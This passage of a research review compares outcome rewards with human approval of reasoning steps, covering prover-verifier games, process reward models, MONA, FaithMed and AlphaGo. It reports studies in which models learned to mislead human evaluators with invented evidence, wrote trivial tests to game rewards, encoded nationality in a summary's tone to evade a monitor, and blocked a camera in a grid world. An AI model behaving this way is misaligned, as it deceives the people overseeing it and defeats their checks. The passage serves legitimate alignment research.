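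Reasoning models sometimes switch languages partway through, which makes their reasoning harder to read. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) found that QwQ-32B-Preview mixed English into 77% of its answers to Chinese versions of MATH-500 problems. They trace the switching to reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Some switches have an obvious use. In one Chinese sentence, the model writes the English word "undefined", which takes one token and is less ambiguous than either Chinese equivalent.

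Blocking English words and forcing the model to reason in Chinese lowered its accuracy by 5.6 points, but the same restriction improved accuracy on fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. DeepSeek-R1 also lost some accuracy when its developers added a reward for keeping to one language.

Other results are just as dependent on the languages involved:

- Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, improved accuracy by forcing models to reason in Latin or Chinese script.
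- *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports that training on English reasoning with key terms left in Korean usually beat training on either language alone.
- *x1* (2026) found slightly larger net gains where a model had started mixing languages more than where it had started mixing them less, by 0.85% to 0.11% on competition problems and 0.26% to 0.21% on easier ones.

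The harm from restricting a model to a single language thus seems to depend on whether the model reasons well in that language. The 5.6 points may also overstate the harm, because blocking words a model has learned to use is more disruptive than training it to write in one language from the start. Text that mixes Chinese and English is also readable to people who know both languages.

### Training models to be checkable

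Kirchner and colleagues tried to train a model to keep its solutions readable. This model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, estimates whether each one is correct. The prover earns reward in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convince it. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones, which makes it harder for the prover to find misleading tricks.

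Over successive rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and contractors judged them faster and more reliably, even though no one had rated solutions during training. By the end they were as easy to judge as the original model's. But the prover was right on only about 60% of problems, compared with about 80% for one trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. The method also depended on the verifier's size. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read.

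The legibility tax may arise because the same text has to both reach the right answer and be easy to check. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) used a separate model for each task. A solver is trained only to get right answers, and a translator rewrites its solution so that a small verifier can check it, keeping the same answer. The translator loses reward if it presents a wrong answer convincingly.

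| Model | Accuracy on grade-school math |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained on answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. Kim and Lee used a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 and did not test whether people find the translations easier to check. They note that the ordinary game may have done badly because its prover could not reason before writing its proof. Even if translation works, a translated solution that shows an answer is right needn't show how the solver found it.

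### Approval without better answers

The sneaky prover is there because a solution can be convincing but wrong. Ordinary training on human preferences has no such opponent. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied how this training affects the people who evaluate the results. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program.

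Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs produced after training, although correctness had barely changed. With one of the reward models for stories, they accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41%. Some arguments now relied on invented or selective evidence. The programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the errors people usually look for.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these experiments in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) and found serious problems. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, but the policy received only the first few hundred, which left out the information needed to answer at least 86% of the questions. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but not for being true.

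They reran one of the two story experiments with full stories and a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they truncated the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the programming experiment, in which the training code had cut off about a third of the problems.

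Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval can encourage misleading answers, and doubt only that the original experiments show how often this happens in practice. People in the original study did approve more wrong answers. Those answers resulted from a reward model that couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones and a policy that usually couldn't work out the right answer. A step labeler who can't check a step is in much the same position as that reward model, so a policy trained on the labels can earn more reward by writing steps that sound right.

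### Readable reasoning as a means of checking

Developers may want readable traces for reasons other than accuracy, so none of this evidence settles whether they should want them. Emmons and colleagues care about readability because it lets people monitor a model, for instance by noticing that it plans to trick a user into granting access to a computer. For that purpose, a readable trace is worth having even if an unreadable one would lead to equally or slightly more accurate answers.

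Valmeekam and colleagues are skeptical of such monitoring. If a trace needn't reflect the computation behind an answer, reading it may give false reassurance, so they would prefer an independent check of the answer itself. Emmons and colleagues argue that on hard enough tasks a model has to write its reasoning down to succeed, which makes the text part of the computation. The maze results complicate this argument, because those models also needed a trace to do well, even though the trace was about a different maze.

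Emmons and colleagues also use a second measure, coverage, which partly meets the objection. It measures whether a trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. A trace from the wrong maze would fail, however neatly written. The five reasoning models scored between 95% and 99%, so a reader of their traces could usually reach the answer. This doesn't prove that the models got there the same way. They need to have done so for a monitor looking for bad intentions, but not for a person who only wants to know whether the answer is right.

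## When does approval teach methods that outcome rewards would not?

Suppose a policy can solve a kind of problem in two ways. Both lead to the right answer 80% of the time, but readers accept only one of them. Training on final answers favors neither method, so the policy mostly keeps using each as often as it did before. Rewarding approval makes it use the accepted method more. If the rejected method succeeds more often, though, the same reward can lower the policy's accuracy.

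### The price of approval

The trade can be calculated for a single choice. Let the reward for a step be

Q + λ · approval,

where Q is the chance of success after the step, approval is 1 if a reader accepts the step and 0 if not, and λ sets how much approval counts. The table applies this to the four steps from the algebra example.

| Step | λ = 0 | λ = 0.20 | λ = 0.40 | λ = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
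| Key substitution | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.15 | 1.35 |
| Unjustified guess that happens to be right | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Restating the question | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Valid substitution into a dead end | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

The key substitution scores highest at every approval weight. Approval still helps, because on outcomes alone the substitution scores only 0.05 higher than the guess. With 16 rollouts from each step, the typical error in measuring that gap is about 0.16, so training would often favor the guess by chance. An approval weight of 0.20 widens the gap to 0.25.

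However, the policy may never write the key substitution, in which case it can't learn from it. Of the other three steps, the guess gives the best chance of success. Restating the question scores higher than the guess once λ exceeds 0.30, and the dead end does so above 0.55. In effect, λ is the largest drop in the chance of success that approval can offset. A developer who sets λ high enough to stop this guess also teaches the policy to choose a step that achieves nothing.

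These thresholds are for a guess that happened to be right, but a policy learns from many guesses. Suppose, as before, that it succeeds 70% of the time after a right guess and 5% of the time after a wrong one. Guessing then scores higher than restating the question if more than 54% of guesses are right on outcomes alone, or more than 85% with λ at 0.20. Approval therefore changes this habit only when guesses are right between 54% and 85% of the time. Below that range, outcome training already discourages guessing, and above it, the policy guesses despite the disapproval.

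### The same answers with different reasoning

Uesato and colleagues ran the first controlled comparison of the two kinds of training on a task in ordinary language, the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. Both versions started from the same 70-billion-parameter model. For the version closest to approval, they trained the model to imitate human-written solutions to about 7,000 problems. For the outcome version, they showed the model five worked examples, had it write 96 solutions to each problem, trained it on the ones with the right answer, and repeated the process. The outcome version needed only a few tokens of human input per problem, while the human-written solutions contained hundreds.

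To test each model, the researchers sampled 96 solutions to every problem and chose one by majority vote or with a reward model. Annotators then looked for flawed steps in 200 solutions from each model that had reached the right answer.

| Training | Method of choosing | Wrong answers | Right answers with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
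| Rewarding right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Rewarding right answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Rewarding high ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then rewarding high ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then rewarding high PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

In the first two rows, the models get nearly the same number of answers right, but the outcome-trained model gives flawed reasoning much more often. The rates of flawed reasoning are rough because annotators disagreed about many solutions. Counting only flaws that both annotators saw, the rates are 4.8% for imitation and 7.9% for outcome training. Counting flaws that at least one annotator saw, they are 18.0% and 31.7%.

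One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model correctly calculates six masks a day, then writes that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", and doubles this to get the right answer, 12. The arithmetic is correct throughout, so a reward for right answers can't discourage the nonsensical sentence.

The methods the policy started with also mattered. When Uesato and colleagues took a model trained to imitate human solutions and trained it further by rewarding right answers, wrong answers fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, while flawed reasoning stayed about the same, at 12.1%. Outcome training seems to have largely preserved the model's existing methods, which would be expected if sound and unsound methods succeed about equally often.

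Imitation differs from approval because people wrote these steps instead of judging them. The last two rows come closer to testing approval. The PRM did no better than the ORM in those rows, but the two reward models were closely related because the researchers had only 1,560 labeled solutions for the PRM and so built it by training the ORM further.

The ORM was trained on outcome labels, but its predictions matched the human step labels more often (85% of the time) than the outcome labels (77%). Timing may explain part of this gap, because a sound early step gets a negative outcome label if the solution later fails, and that failure can't be predicted from the text so far. But the results were similar for final steps alone. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. If so, outcome labels can teach approved methods indirectly,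 through a reward model that checks the reasoning. In the table, rewarding high ORM scores instead of right answers cut flawed reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%.

They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. The ProcessBench data showed that wrong steps lead to right answers more often on harder problems, so the indirect route may work less well there.

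The paper's abstract reports its best-known figures: wrong answers fell from 16.8% to 12.7%, and flawed reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%. The starting figures come from other teams' earlier systems, which used the models Codex and PaLM. The final figures come from a model that combines both kinds of training, since it imitated human solutions and then learned from an ORM, so these figures do not compare one kind with the other.

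Sound reasoning also made it more useful to let the models decline problems. When they could decline 30% of problems, the error rate on the rest fell about fivefold for the model that had imitated people and threefold for the outcome-trained one. Wrong answers may be easier for a reward model to detect if right answers usually come with sound steps. But the sounder methods showed no clear advantage on new material. On pre-algebra problems from MATH, every model got between 60% and 70% wrong, whatever its type of training.

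### Arguments for supervising the process

*The spectrum* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022) is an essay from Ought, a research organization that was working on AI for scientific literature reviews. It gives two reasons to care how a system reaches its results. The first is that the outcome may not be available. Someone who wants to know the effects of a policy over thirty years can't wait thirty years for a training signal. Engineers had the same problem with the James Webb Space Telescope, and trusted it because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. In such cases, outcome rewards aren't available as an alternative to approval.

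Second, a system may learn to game the outcome measure, which can record whether things seem good rather than whether they are good. If corrupting the measure is easier than doing the task, a capable enough system trained on the measure will eventually corrupt it.

In Ought's example of a business adviser, training on outcomes teaches the adviser to make decisions that look good in hindsight, while training on process teaches it to make decisions that look good to a supervisor in advance. Ought also describes a compromise in which the supervisor narrows the choice to actions that look about equally good, and a model of long-term results picks among them.

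The essay concedes that training a whole system on its results will almost always do better on any single metric. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end outperformed systems built from understandable parts. The essay's case therefore depends on tasks where no single metric captures what people want.

Lightman and colleagues make a similar argument, that step labels reward acceptable reasoning directly instead of using results as a stand-in for it. They also argue that this need not reduce performance. They report a negative "alignment tax", the term for performance lost by using a safer method, meaning that their method performed better. On questions from recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, their PRM chose a right answer from 100 attempts 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for their ORM and 61.3% for majority voting.

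"Let's Verify Step by Step" also reports a smaller experiment that used the large process reward model (PRM) in place of human labelers, so that PRMs and outcome reward models (ORMs) could be trained on identical solutions. The PRM did better at every amount of data. ORMs also did better when the large PRM, rather than an answer key, decided which solutions were right. The paper explains that an answer key accepts right answers with faulty reasoning, and an ORM trained on such solutions learns to accept the faults. It attributes the near tie in the GSM8K study to that study's small number of step labels.

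All of these tests involve choosing among finished solutions, so the negative tax may not apply to training a policy. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, PRM800K scores improved or ruined a policy depending on how the scores were combined.

### Approving an action before its results are known

At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the argument about foresight into a training method. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, a post that discusses Stuhlmüller and Byun's proposal, now gives it as another name for that idea. In MONA, an overseer looks at each action and forecasts how much it will improve the agent's prospects. The agent learns to maximize

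reward for the action itself + the overseer's forecast.

MONA rewards each action using the overseer's forecast of how useful it will be, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses the rewards that actually follow. Under MONA, the agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look useful to the overseer. Each forecast counts only toward its own action, so approvals don't add up over a reasoning trace. An accurate overseer also gives no approval to a step that only restates an earlier one.

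This kind of approval is a prediction of a step's advantage. An overseer who can't tell whether a lucky guess is right has to base the prediction on how often such guesses are right. If one guess in five is right, as in the earlier example, the predicted advantage is 0.18 − 0.40 = −0.22, although the actual advantage of this guess is +0.30.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA where the outcome reward had a known flaw. In one task, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. It earned one reward for correct tests and another for code that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on proper tests the researchers had held back. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better. Both versions used the same rewards,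 but under MONA the model got no credit for the tests when its code later passed them.

In a second task, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favorably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. A monitor that penalized mentions of nationality did not detect this. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

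The loan experiment is stronger evidence about withholding credit for results than about approval. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the outcome was much the same. They think the model was already unlikely to mention it. The difference came from not rewarding the summary for the decision that followed.

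The quality of the forecast mattered more in a simple grid world, where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. The researchers added increasing amounts of noise to a perfect forecast. The fully short-sighted agent behaved as intended more consistently when the forecast was better. With a noisy forecast, the agent had to consider more of its future rewards to do the task well, but if it considered rewards too far ahead, it learned to block the camera. Even with a lot of noise, some settings in between gave good performance without the agent blocking the camera.

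The forecast also has to be independent of the result. For the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's opinion with a rollout, in which a frozen copy of the model read the summary and made the decision. The agent learned to sway the frozen model with the tone of its summaries, and the cheating returned. Math-Shepherd and other methods use rollouts in much the same way to label mathematical steps. Rollouts are safer in math because an answer key is hard to influence, but they measure a step's usefulness only as well as the final check measures success.

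An overseer could ask other people for a better forecast, for instance by opening a prediction market. That would let the agent learn plans the overseer can't follow, but traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and never mention that the reward would be undeserved.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. A model can still write code that recognizes the expected tests and returns stored answers, or persuade an overseer that a bad action is a good one. MONA also limits what a model can discover, because a step that looks pointless to the overseer earns no reward, even if it would have worked well. For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They proposed it for more capable systems whose cheating people might not detect.

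### When the method is part of the goal

In some fields, a right answer reached by the wrong method is only a partial success. A doctor who prescribes the right drug after misreading the guideline may harm the next patient. In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical questions by searching for evidence, and rewarded them for following the practices of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear clinical question, acquiring relevant evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient, and assessing the decision.

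Clinicians helped write 26 criteria, which the researchers reduced to 15 by merging or removing those that overlapped or hardly ever distinguished one solution from another. A language model then judged each step by the criteria that applied to it, so the reward is a prediction of what clinicians would approve. The credit for a step was

outcome advantage + 0.05 · process advantage.

The outcome advantage compares a whole solution with other attempts at the same question. The process advantage compares a step with other steps written in a similar situation, so a step that is only acceptable gets no extra reward. The weight of 0.05 isn't comparable to λ in the algebra example, because both advantages are rescaled before they are added, but approval still breaks ties in practice. If all eight attempts at a question succeed, or all fail, every outcome advantage is zero, and only the process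 advantage can favor some steps over others.

Accuracy rose along with the quality of the reasoning. A 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 47.8% across seven medical benchmarks with both rewards, compared with 41.0% with the outcome reward alone. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 61.2%, up from 56.5%. The smaller model improved on all seven benchmarks. More than half of the larger model's gain came from one set of medical calculations, and it did worse on one benchmark than with the outcome reward alone.

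The most direct evidence that approval taught particular practices comes from removing one group of criteria at a time from the smaller model's reward while keeping the outcome reward. Without the criteria for appraising evidence, the model's appraisal score fell from 44.9 to about 35.6. Removing the criteria for acquiring, applying or assessing lowered the corresponding score by more than eight points in each case.

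Adding step rewards to the outcome reward helped less when the models had first imitated solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. It then raised accuracy by 1.1 points for the smaller of the two models and 2.1 for the other. As in the GSM8K study, imitation may already have taught some of the methods that approval would have encouraged.

In one printed example, a child with leprosy has four skin patches. The guideline prescribes three drugs for patients with six or more patches and two for those with fewer. An untrained model chose three drugs, reasoning that more antibiotics should cover more disease. The trained model's reasoning included the number of patches, and it chose two drugs. The researchers selected this example, and they acknowledge that a model may learn to satisfy the criteria while still making unsupported claims. A language model assigned the scores, so the higher scores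 don't prove that clinicians would see the same improvement in the reasoning.

### Moves that people would not have chosen

Outcome rewards can also teach methods that approval might not, as in the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game how good it was. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no human overseer would have forecast its value.

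*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, later gave a more systematic comparison of learning from self-play and learning from human moves. AlphaGo Zero trained only by playing against itself, while another network of the same design was trained to predict the moves of human players. That network correctly predicted 60.4% of moves in games from the online server KGS, a record, and predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did. Yet AlphaGo Zero was the much stronger player, and beat the program trained on human games within its first 24 hours of training.

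AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm but was first trained on human games. Master also used some hand-designed features, so the human games may not explain the whole difference.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many human methods, including standard corner sequences, but later came to prefer variations that nobody had known. It also learned ladders, long chains of captures that beginners learn early, only late in its training. A teacher who approved only of familiar play would have held it back at several points.

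Predicting a move differs from approving of it, since a professional may admire a move they wouldn't have played. Go also suits outcome rewards unusually well. The rules determine the winner exactly, a program can play millions of games, and a bad move hurts no one. Stuhlmüller and Byun's reasons for supervising the process don't apply to Go.

People can also change what they approve of after seeing the results. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analyzed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They used KataGo, another superhuman program, to compare each move's chance of winning with that of the best alternative. The quality of play changed little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game.

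Before the change, new moves were on average 0.61 points worse than familiar ones on the paper's quality index. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and new ones by 1.11, which narrowed the gap to 0.10. Professionals also tried new moves more often.

The players were doing more than memorizing the programs' moves. Quality also rose among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and in moves 21 to 50, by which point nearly every game has reached a position with no precedent.

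The study measured the quality and novelty of play but did not track whether players adopted particular moves from AlphaGo. It also compared play across periods, so other changes after 2016 could have contributed. Because a program judged the quality of play, the scores may favor the way programs play. Even so, the timing suggests that professionals learned from moves they would once have rejected. They could learn from these moves because anyone who doubted one could play on and see who won.
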